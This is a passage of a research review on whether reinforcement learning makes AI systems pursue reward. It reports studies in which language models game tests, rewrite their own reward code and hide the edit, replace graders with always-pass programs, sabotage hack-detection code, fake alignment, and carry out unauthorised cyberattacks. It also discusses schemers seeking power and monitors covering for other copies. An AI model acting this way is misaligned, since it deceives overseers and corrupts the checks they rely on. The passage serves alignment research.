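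In CoinRun, the critic helped to train the policy but didn't take part in its decisions, and the two ended up favouring different things. The critic in Byrnes's account takes part in every decision and keeps learning, so reward can go on correcting it. This makes it much more plausible that the critic would eventually turn reward into the goal, but Byrnes doubts that it must. If the first rewards always come with finishing a task, the agent may come to want the finished task, the reward or both, and it's hard to predict which. An agent that wants the finished task can then avoid situations where finishing the task and getting reward no longer coincide, so the critic never receives the rewards that would change it.

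Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, replied that this works only if reward and the task match almost perfectly in ordinary use. Otherwise, small mismatches will favour reward over the task, as they did when the trash robot's trainer missed one can in twenty. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, gave the example that an AI trained on human ratings can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes accepted the point "other things equal", but noted that other parts of the training method can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. Regularisation, for example, typically penalises a network for having large weights.

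Christiano also doubts that reward alone could produce the details of people's fear of death or their wish for their children to succeed. Byrnes calls the actor-critic account of the brain a conjecture, and would weaken Turner's claim to only say that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward.

### Better planners and better predictions

The cognitive neuroscientist Seth Herd has a similar picture of the brain but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In an answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Herd argues that Turner's claim may be true of some AI systems but probably not of the advanced ones that people should worry about. Simple agents repeat whatever has worked, while more capable ones predict the results of their actions, or choose a future state and plan how to reach it, as people do when a decision is important. Herd expects a smart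 agent to maximise reward if it chooses by predicted reward and its predictions are accurate.

Human behaviour is hard to reconcile with this argument, because many people would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give them a simulated life as rewarding as they liked. Herd argues that people do optimise for reward, but badly. They add up future reward by imagining a few vivid outcomes, and the thought of abandoning their family is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs everything else. A more rational person would add up the rewards more accurately and be more likely to enter the machine.

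This explanation can treat any choice against reward as a mistake about reward, so it's hard to see what evidence would count against it. Another participant in the discussion objected that some very rational people knowingly give up pleasure for the things they care about most. Their skill at planning seems to make them better at pursuing those things, and there is no sign that it draws them towards pleasure.

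Byrnes and Herd agree about most of the mechanism but disagree about whether greater intelligence brings an agent's value estimates closer to the true reward. It does in problems small enough for every value to be stored in a table, if the conditions of the theorems hold. But an agent in a world too large to explore could become much better at planning while its critic still rates family above pleasure, because the agent never has the experiences that would change those ratings.

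### How PPO and GRPO use value estimates

Value estimates have a smaller role in the policy gradient methods that developers use for large language models. In PPO, the model being trained (the policy) writes an answer and a grader scores it. A critic, often about as large as the model, predicts the score from the unfinished answer. The update makes a token (a word or part of one) more likely if the outcome after it was better than the critic had predicted. Within each round of updates, PPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion, commonly 20% (from 10% to 12%, for example). After training, developers drop the critic and release only the policy.

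GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no learned critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The result, Aᵢ, is the advantage of answer i, and it multiplies the update for every token in that answer. For example, the model might write four answers to a maths problem, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one.

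| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

Training reinforces a correct answer most when correct answers are rare in its group, and a group in which every answer is correct produces no update. Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would leave the advantages unchanged, so only relative rewards matter. If one answer somehow scores 10, while two correct answers score 1 each and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 3 and each correct answer gets an advantage of −0.49, so training makes those correct answers less likely.

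The group average partly replaces a critic, since it estimates the reward the current model can expect on that question. But the program computes it from the four answers, uses it once and discards it. A finished model trained with PPO or GRPO has no critic, so its goals, if it has any, can't consist of a critic's estimates. If its weights are frozen, it will also keep those goals when the rewards stop.

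The policy network might still contain value estimates of its own. A model could learn to judge how well its answer is going, and Herd thinks training with a powerful critic could lead the model to form a general concept of what earns reward. Researchers would have to look for such a concept in the policy itself.

Developers can also use reward to choose outputs after training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The whole system then searches for high-reward answers, even if the language model itself doesn't. If each answer independently has a one in four chance of being correct and the reward model never makes a mistake, the highest-scoring of four answers is correct about 68% of the time.

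### A policy that learns to follow reward

gwern's broader objection is that policy gradient methods are the least important case. They are what an engineer falls back on when nothing smarter is available, gwern argues, and earlier researchers expected highly capable agents to plan with learned models. So far, events have only partly supported this. Developers train the most capable language models with policy gradients, and researchers at Cohere, an AI company, reported in 2024 that REINFORCE worked better than PPO for training on human feedback.

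But gwern also argues that a policy gradient method can itself produce an agent that optimises reward. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and the left one usually pays out. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left. If training stops and the levers are then swapped, it will keep choosing left forever. A network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as inputs can learn to adapt if the levers often swap during training. Even with its weights frozen, it picks the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then changes to the other one.

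The number of failures the network needs depends on the odds. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. A failure is then four times as likely if the levers have swapped. If the odds of a recent swap were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, five failures in a row multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not. The network can learn to behave as if it had done this calculation, even though REINFORCE includes no model of the levers.

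This is a good counterexample to the claim that policy gradients can't produce agents that follow reward. The robot with three logits kept pressing a button that no longer brought reward and ignored the light switch that now did. The network with a memory would move to the new source of reward, at least among the levers it knows. The agent in the coloured spheres experiment also received its past reward but ignored it, perhaps because its training had never required it to check. Policies seem to learn to follow reward when training requires it.

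Even the network with a memory may not have reward as its goal in Turner's sense, since it may use the reward signal only to learn which lever is better. To test this, an experimenter would have to give it a way to increase the signal without choosing the better lever.

### Selection by designers, and positions from 2025 and 2026

Another reply to Turner is that researchers keep the algorithms that earn the most reward and discard the others. Dreamer is a product of this selection, and so is Mei and Osband's 2026 method for learning more from rare successes. On this view, the field is moving towards agents that maximise reward, even if no existing algorithm is guaranteed to produce one.

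Turner thought this pressure was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. Another problem is that researchers compare algorithms on benchmarks where an agent normally earns reward by doing the task, so an algorithm that makes agents good at the task does as well as one that makes them want reward. If an agent finds a bug in the scoring, its designers may well fix the bug or discard the agent. Selection by designers is therefore a good reason to expect more capable agents, but a weaker reason to expect agents that would choose the button over the can.

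Researchers still start from different assumptions. The two 2026 papers by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy assume an agent that optimises the reward it is given, while Turner's 2025 note treats whether agents do this as a question for experiments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several kinds of reward-seeker, which would behave differently. One kind wants a high total reward for the episode, and another wants a high return on its current action, because the return is what strengthens an action in training.

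In the corridor with γ at 0.7, the first kind would walk to the far end for the reward of 10. The second would take the first door, because the far reward is worth only 0.4 at the start. A third kind wants developers to select and deploy it, and would give up either reward to make that more likely. Redwood Research excludes rote habits, such as hardcoding the answer to a faulty test, from all three kinds because a model can pick up such a habit without caring about reward.

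## Specification gaming and reward tampering in language models, from 2024

Turner acknowledged in 2025 that a language model has already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so it may have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. What a model has read about AI affects how it behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that differed in how it described AI. A larger share of invented documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while documents about misbehaving AI made misbehaviour more common. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that discuss cheating without giving examples of it can make a model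 cheat more or less often.

The term "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming and reward tampering. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts a list, and a program tests the function on ten lists. Hardcoding the ten answers would be specification gaming, while rewriting the test program so that any function gets full marks would be reward tampering.

### A chance to edit the reward code

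In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", an experiment in which they took a model trained only to be helpful and trained it further on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. Early on, the model earned reward by flattery or by agreeing with a user's political views, and later by altering a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished its work. In the final environment, which the researchers kept out of training, the model could edit the code that computed its own reward.

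The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. In seven of those 45, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. The original model, which hadn't been through the earlier tasks, never tampered in 100,000 trials. At a rate of 0.14% it would have done so about 137 times, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Learning to game milder tasks therefore led to reward tampering, but only rarely. Alex Turner, whose later essay gives a lower count of 8 in 33,000, takes the result as support for the 2022 prediction that trained systems wouldn't care about the reward signal. A low rate is evidence against a strong drive to get reward by any means, but it is weaker evidence if the model usually failed to notice that it could edit the code, or expected its developers to object.

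In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two small models answer questions and grade their own answers from 0 to 1 during training. In one version of the experiment, the grade was the reward, so a model could raise its reward simply by grading itself higher. If honest work earns 0.2 on average, a model that always gives itself a 1 averages 0.8 more per answer, however bad its answers are.

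When Llama-3.1-8B trained this way on writing summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, its accuracy was about 0.20. Africa and Ting also ran a version in which the models graded themselves but the grades didn't affect the reward. In that version, the grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades set the reward, so a good part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Like the trash robot's constant button presses, the high grades may have been only a habit, since Africa and Ting didn't test whether the models would switch to another output if that were rewarded instead.

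### Fifty-two invented quirks

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude Haiku model to seek high scores from reward models, the AI graders that stand in for human raters during training. They invented 52 quirks for these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They taught the model about the quirks through synthetic document finetuning, then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit most of them and hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited five other quirks that were described in the documents but left out of the later training.

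The model had to combine what it had read about graders with a general tendency to do what graders like, so separate habits wouldn't produce this result. Adams and Dickinson's rats similarly combined two things they had learned separately when they stopped pressing a lever for a spoiled pellet.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) instead of reinforcement learning. Their model also exploited the five unpractised quirks. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers exploited the practised quirks more than before, but the unpractised ones less. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their data may have included answers that passed up chances to exploit unpractised quirks, and the imitating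 model would have learned to pass them up too. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence that imitation can't teach a model to please graders.

Another test used quirks that the models first encountered in their prompts. A news article attributed a preference, such as a liking for bullet points, either to a reward model or to somebody else, such as a mathematician. During training, the Haiku model's tendency to favour the reward model's preferences over other people's grew by 11 percentage points. The Llama model's tendency grew only slightly, which could be noise.

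Language models can therefore learn to please graders as a fairly general aim. It is much less clear that they would do so without help, because some of the training answers came from a model that Marks and colleagues had prompted to show the behaviour. In the Llama version, the prompt told the model that its goal was to maximise the reward model's score.

### When cheating leads to other misbehaviour

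Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They used programming tasks from Claude's real training that they knew a model could exploit, and told the model about the exploits through invented documents or its prompt. One exploit was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the correct answer succeeds. Another was to exit the program with a success code before the tests could fail.

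Once the model had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to be aligned. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. They hadn't rewarded any of these behaviours. The effect resembles the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced by imitation, but here it came from reinforcement learning.

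MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the instructions during training to say that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. They think the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with being a bad AI, and that permission broke the association. If so, the effect of a reward depends partly on how the model interprets the rewarded action. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens ways of thinking without specifying a goal. The wider misbehaviour, such as framing a colleague or helping a criminal, earns no reward, so it is poor evidence that the model had reward as its goal.

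The result has been hard to reproduce. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found that most of the openly available models they used learned to cheat, but the models' other behaviour varied a lot. Average misalignment across the tests ranged from about 2% to 15% in the cheating models they describe in detail. Much of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one model did 65% of the time. In two of the four models, the invented documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so reward can't have caused all of it. Golechha and colleagues also tried six wordings of the instructions and found no clear benefit from giving the models permission to cheat.

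Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, left out the documents and let two models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, discover exploits for themselves. Both came to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but neither showed much sign of wider misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov tried to cause it by adding instructions that called cheating a clear sign of a misaligned model. The models briefly cheated less, then went back to cheating without mentioning the instructions.

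OpenAI's researchers reported a similar result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After training on reward hacking, GPT-4o scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, although an internal feature they associate with a "toxic persona" became more active. The models that Yudelson and Ivanov used can become broadly misaligned, as they do after imitating insecure code. The invented documents may matter because they present "reward hacking" as a single trait of a particular kind of AI.

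### How often models game their tasks

The evaluation organisation METR found gaming in models that developers had trained in the ordinary way. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks but in every run of one AI research task. METR thinks the difference may be partly because the research tasks let the model see the whole scoring function. In one case, o3 replaced the program that judged its answers with one that always reported success.

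o3 often seemed to know that it was cheating. After it had planned one of these exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on one task, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences.

METR adds that models receive no reward for their scores in these evaluations. So o3 may have wrongly believed that it would be rewarded, or it may have kept working in a way that had been rewarded in training, as a robot with frozen weights keeps binning trash after someone cuts its reward wire.

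A broader study, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026), built eight settings, most of them outside programming. In one, a customer service model had to share a link for customers to rate it, and could game the task by leaving out the link when a customer was angry. In another, one of several task files was empty, and the model could make up an answer because the checking program looked only at the format.

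Every leading model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least. To test whether reinforcement learning was responsible, the study compared four pairs of openly available models from before and after training to reason. Gaming rose by between 32% and 170% in relative terms, so a model that gamed 10% of its tasks before this training would game between 13% and 27% afterwards. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

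This is good evidence that reinforcement learning makes gaming more common, even on tasks unlike those in training. But more capable models can also carry out exploits that weaker ones can't, and some earlier models struggled to make any progress on the harder tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell how much of the increase comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning it taught.

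Many models stop gaming if they have an acceptable alternative. When the researchers told models that they could skip a task they couldn't do, the rate of gaming in the empty-file setting fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for all the others. This option helped less in the programming settings. A model that cared only about its score seems to have little reason to take the option, since made-up answers would still have passed the check.

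Whether a model has cheated can also depend on how its instructions are interpreted. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that the task was a test of its ability to play chess, and left a chess engine available. Astra used the engine in all 20 games without saying so. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, Astra played five games without the engine and lost them all.

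*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, October 2026) noted that developers' own documents still showed reward hacking in recent leading models. The rate may now be falling. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

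### What a model means by "reward"

Many people took these findings as proof that Turner had been wrong in 2022. Turner replied in a follow-up essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. The original essay was about agents that try to increase the reward signal for its own sake, and Turner argues that language models had shown almost only specification gaming. A model that hardcodes answers has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it may not be trying to increase the reward that the training program then records.

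Models sometimes mention reward in their reasoning. If a model writes "To get higher reward, I should hardcode the answers", Turner sees at least four possible explanations. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be imitating how AIs talk about reward in its training text. It may want reward as a means to some other end, such as keeping its current goals. Or it may want reward for its own sake, the only one of the four that would contradict the 2022 essay.

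We can't tell which of these explanations is right from the sentence or the cheating that follows it, but some of them make different predictions. If someone explains that reward no longer depends on the task, a model that uses the word "reward" loosely should lose interest in it, while a model that wants reward should start looking for what reward now depends on.

### Gaming as the pursuit of reward

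The opposing view is that systematic gaming is the pursuit of reward by an agent that can't reach the reward signal. A model that exploits the tests in one task and flatters the judge in another would then have a consistent aim, and would tamper with the training computer if it had access. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* supports part of this view. It describes a change from agents finding exploits by accident to models reasoning about how they will be evaluated and deliberately doing whatever scores well.

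One commenter on Turner's follow-up essay describes a model as a "weak" reward optimiser if it does whatever would make the untampered reward function give a higher score. Everitt and colleagues' current-RF agent, which judges plans by its current reward function, is similar. The commenter doubts that the difference between weak and strong optimisation matters much, because a model in use normally has no reward signal to overwrite. Others replied that the difference affects which safeguards developers need, and that future models may keep receiving reward after release.

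It is not always clear whether a behaviour is specification gaming or reward tampering. One commenter raised a case in which an AI, told to make a function run faster, overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. Another suggested treating the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming. But during Yudelson and Ivanov's training, GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success, which is hard to describe as an unusual solution to the task. If tampering means changing the mechanism that computes the reward, GPT-OSS learned to tamper through ordinary reinforcement learning.

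If gaming comes from a general drive for reward, it should appear wherever a model can raise its score by cheating, and should extend to tampering when that works better. The evidence for the first prediction is mixed. The increase in gaming outside programming supports it, but Yudelson and Ivanov found that their models cheated readily on tasks similar to those in training and often did badly elsewhere. In one maze task, a model could have searched the files for the reward function and exploited it. It usually didn't look, but the few times it did, it found the function and exploited it. They conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them.

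Models also differ in how broadly they generalise from the exploits they learn. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after finetuning on some exploits, GPT-OSS models used new ones whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

Denison and colleagues' model rarely tampered when it could, while GPT-OSS tampered regularly once training had rewarded it for doing so. Both results fit the simple account that models do more of whatever has earned reward, and more of similar things. Neither result requires reward to be the model's goal. A drive for reward could still explain GPT-OSS's behaviour in familiar tasks, but it would have to be weak to explain why the model gave up so easily in unfamiliar ones.

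Turner's position also has a weakness, which is that no amount of specification gaming can count against it, because the 2022 essay wasn't about gaming. In 2026, researchers began to test both views in a better way, by changing what a model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same.

### Two predictions

Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than it seemed in 2022. One reason is that a model may have read that smart AIs always try to get reward, come to see itself as a smart AI, and act accordingly. Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and has set out what would prove this prediction wrong.

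The first prediction fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication describes a system that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it prefers more reward without completing the task to completing the task without more reward. It must do so more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
2. This behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or finetuning on examples of doing so.
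3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

Denison and colleagues' model falls far short of the 70% threshold. GPT-OSS comes closer to meeting the third condition, but Yudelson and Ivanov's results don't suggest that it would choose reward that reliably on unfamiliar kinds of task. The third condition may also be hard to apply. For example, a model that makes up a summary to pass a format check has found an unintended way to complete the task, but has arguably also deceived the process that assigns its reward.

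A more recent candidate is Hacker-Opus, a model that Anthropic researchers trained on reward hacking. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues report that it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which the original model never did. They consider reward hacking a plausible cause. The attacks alone wouldn't settle whether Turner's prediction holds, because that also depends on whether Hacker-Opus prefers reward to the task in more than 70% of clear choices and whether its training counts as standard.

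The second prediction, about where such behaviour comes from, fails only if the first one does and there is also evidence that the model wasn't acting out what it had read about AI. Turner would accept any of three kinds of evidence: the same result in a model that has never read about AI, the same result after researchers remove the model's stereotypes about badly behaved AI, or a credible analysis that traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone. Tice and colleagues controlled what their models read about AI from the start, which suggests that researchers could run the first test on a small model. But a model that small might be too weak to work out where its reward comes from.

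## When training should favour agents that think about reward, from December 2025

Turner's conditions could help researchers recognise a reward optimiser, but not predict which kinds of training would produce one. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research addressed this question in December 2025 in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They start from the principle that a pattern of thought gains influence over a model when it causes behaviour that training reinforces. Both sides of the 2022 argument could accept this principle.

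Such a pattern can be very simple. The trash robot might have one that makes it grab anything trash-like in the middle of its camera's view, and training will strengthen that pattern if grabbing trash brings reward. Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motivation if it favours whatever actions the model expects to lead to some result, such as high reward or just a closing bracket after every opening one. They use the word to predict behaviour and don't claim that the network has a separate part for each motivation.

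### A coding agent and its rewards

To compare motivations, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects for a model that is learning to write code. The model's actions determine how many tests its code passes and what score a reward model gives, and the two add up to its reward. The reward determines which patterns of thought training strengthens, and therefore which ones influence the model after deployment. That influence can lead to later results, such as long-term power or a large number of paperclips.

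Suppose ten tests and a reward model grade a model's code, and one of the tests expects a wrong answer. A model that aims to write correct code passes nine tests. A model that aims to pass tests passes all ten, but may neglect the reward model. A model that aims for high reward passes all ten and also writes in the style the reward model scores highly. Training therefore favours the model that aims for reward over the one the developers intended, as it did when the trash robot's trainer missed one can in twenty.

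It also matters exactly what the model wants. If it wants a high number in the file that logs its rewards, and passing tests is the only way to get one, training will favour this motivation. But if the model finds a way to edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, the edit will not strengthen the motivation behind it.

Three kinds of motivation can earn full reward in this graph. A model may want reward itself, or something closely connected to it, such as influence in deployment. It may be what Mallen and Shlegeris call a schemer, which wants a distant result, such as paperclips, and seeks reward so that training leaves it able to pursue that result later. Or it may have a "kludge" of narrower drives that together earn reward throughout its training, such as wanting to pass any tests it is given and to flatter anyone who reads its work.

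These models would behave alike in training but could differ greatly in deployment. The reward-seeker would probably keep doing what training would reward, if only because it might still be in training. The schemer would try to gain power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal. The kludge is harder to predict, since some collections of drives would lead to much the same behaviour as in training and others would lead to dangerous behaviour.

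Varied training puts a kludge of separate drives at a disadvantage. A model given a new task may have no drive suited to that task but still be able to work out what the grader will reward. A general desire to please the grader then earns reward immediately, and training strengthens it. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one drive for each may be enough.

### What breaks the tie

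When several motivations earn the same reward, something else determines which one the model ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on the prior as well as the evidence. Reward is the evidence, and the prior includes everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely.

The prior includes what the model was already inclined to do. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that when a policy gradient chooses among fixed policies, those with less than the highest reward disappear. Among policies that tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start keeps increasing its lead. Suppose a model acts on one successful motivation in 2% of episodes, on an equally successful one in 1%, and fails in the rest. By the time it fails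 in only 1% of episodes, it acts on the first motivation in about 97% and the second in 2%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same winner-take-all pattern in a model of GRPO.

Barzdukas and colleagues also demonstrated selection in a small language model. They trained Gemma 3 1B by imitation to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answers correctly when a question has the label A and refuses when it has the label B, while Bob does the opposite. At first the model used each name about half the time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. It became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 40% to 63% with label A and fell from 40% to zero with label B. Training had selected the whole Alice policy, including her refusals on label B, which the reinforcement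 learning never tested. The two policies were artificial, however, and a real model's motivations may not divide so cleanly into separate policies.

A bias towards simplicity might favour reward-seekers and schemers, because a single general goal could take up less of the network than many separate drives. A bias towards speed might instead favour a kludge of such drives, since acting from habit requires less thought than working out what the grader will reward. Mallen and Shlegeris also mention a counting argument for schemers, which is that there are many possible long-term goals and nearly all of them give a model a reason to seek reward in training. A commenter objected that the number of possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn, which seems right.

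More training weakens some of these influences. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but could cheat on all of them, so honest work earns an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1. If cheating is rare enough at first, the model learns to work honestly. With enough further training, it switches to cheating, because cheating also earns reward on the tasks it can't solve honestly. In this example, a good starting point can delay a motivation that earns more reward but can't prevent it permanently.

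### Reward as an end or as a means

In January 2026 Mallen extended the argument to "fitness-seekers", which include reward-seekers and models that aim to influence deployment. According to Redwood Research, anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find the others plausible too, because their goals are also simple and apply throughout training. For example, when a language model receives a single undiscounted reward at the end of each episode, every action has the same return. Training then can't distinguish a model whose goal is a high reward for the episode from one whose goal is a high return on its current action.

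Schemers also seek reward, but as a means to a long-term goal. This requires an extra piece of reasoning, something like "seek reward only while this serves my long-term goal". If reward always serves that goal in training, the reasoning never changes the model's behaviour and may gradually disappear, which would leave a model that wants reward as an end. This is a speculative reason to expect fewer schemers, and a schemer that sometimes has to choose between reward and its goal would keep using the reasoning.

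The difference could matter for safety. Suppose developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. A monitor that shares a long-term goal with the other copy has a good reason to cover for it, but one that wants reward for its own work has little reason to, at least while developers can recognise misbehaviour when they see it.

Developers could try to tell whether a model wants reward as an end or as a means by using what Mallen calls an honest test. They truthfully offer the model high reward for doing something harmful or useless in an isolated setting. A model that wants reward for the current episode should accept, even if it knows that its developers will try to train this tendency away. A model that wants to influence deployment should refuse, and so should most schemers.

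The test works only if the model believes the offer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any mention of reward by speculating at length about the real purpose of its environment and what its developers wanted it to think. Its reasoning was compatible with nearly any interpretation. If developers train against the results of honest tests, they could teach a reward-seeker to distrust the offer, or they could favour models that hide what they want.

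Mallen thinks the general pattern is already visible. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published in May 2026, describes current models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. Its examples include hardcoding tests and playing down problems, but a kludge of narrow drives would also produce these behaviours.

### Developers and reflection

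The simple graph treats reward as the only thing that determines which motivations survive. In practice, developers also test a model before release and change its training if they don't like what they find. This selects against reward-seekers that the tests expose. It may also select for schemers, which have a reason to look good in tests.

The graph also ignores the order in which a model learns things. If developers penalise a model early on for a crude exploit, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. This kind of history is central to Turner's view of reward as a chisel, and Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their approach won't be very helpful if such history matters a lot.

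Oliver Habryka commented that the approach also leaves out reflection. A capable model might examine its own motivations, notice that they conflict, and decide which ones to keep. Mallen agreed in a May 2026 clarification and wrote that reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. Similarly, many human motivations come from culture as well as from natural selection. If AI systems come to share memories and influence each other over long periods, their motivations could keep changing after training ends, and may become hard to predict from the rewards they received.

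### Equations for a habit of thought

*Physics of RL*, published in March 2026, expresses the selection argument as a small mathematical model. It counts a model as a reward-seeker if it habitually reasons about wanting reward, whether as an end or as a means, and acts accordingly. Let p be the share of episodes in which the model reasons this way, S its average reward in those episodes, and L its average reward in the others. L is called local skill, because it comes from methods that suit a particular environment. The expected reward is

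J = p·S + (1 − p)·L

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. The essay assumes that each one follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, as training adjusts an underlying number. For p, this number is z:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here z is the log-odds of thinking about reward, or ln(p/(1 − p)). The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), so a small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. Each unit of p changes J by S − L. Multiplying the two gives the effect of z on expected reward, and training moves z at a rate proportional to that effect. The same steps give the rates for x, the log-odds of S, and y, the log-odds of L:

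dz/dt = p(1 − p)(S − L)

dx/dt = α·p·S(1 − S)

dy/dt = β·(1 − p)·L(1 − L)

The constants α and β describe how easy each skill is to learn, and both are 1 in the examples below. A skill improves only in the episodes that use it, so p appears in the second equation and 1 − p in the third.

Suppose a model thinks about reward in one episode in a thousand, and that this helps, with S at 0.6 and L at 0.3. The log-odds of thinking about reward then grow at 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.3, or about 0.0003 per unit of time. The log-odds of local skill grow at 0.999 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.21, which is 700 times as fast. After about five units of time, local skill reaches 0.6, the same as S, so thinking about reward no longer has an advantage, and p is still about 0.001.

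In a single environment, a rare habit of thinking about reward will usually stay rare even if it is useful. It can still become common if the skills specific to that environment are very hard to learn, or if the model quickly gets better at using its thoughts about reward.

### A thousand environments

The result can change when a model trains in many environments at once, because a habit it learns in one may carry over to the others. If a fraction c of the training effect in each environment carries over to every other, then training in N similar environments multiplies the habit's growth rate by 1 + (N − 1)c. With full transfer across 1,000 environments, the growth rate of thinking about reward rises from 0.0003 to 0.3, which exceeds the 0.21 rate for local skill if that skill doesn't transfer at all.

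However, a faster start doesn't guarantee that the habit of thinking about reward will win. Its log-odds must rise by 6.9 for it to occur in half of all episodes, while the log-odds of local skill must rise by only 1.25 to close the gap. The table shows the equations' results for 1,000 environments under different assumptions about transfer.

| What transfers | Initial rate, thinking about reward | Initial rate, local skill | Result |
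|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0003 | 0.21 | The habit stays rare |
| The habit | 0.3 | 0.21 | It peaks at about 0.6% of episodes, then declines |
| The habit and the skill of using it | 0.3 | 0.21 | It takes over after about 3 units of time |
| The same, plus 1% of local skill | 0.3 | 2.3 | The habit stays rare |

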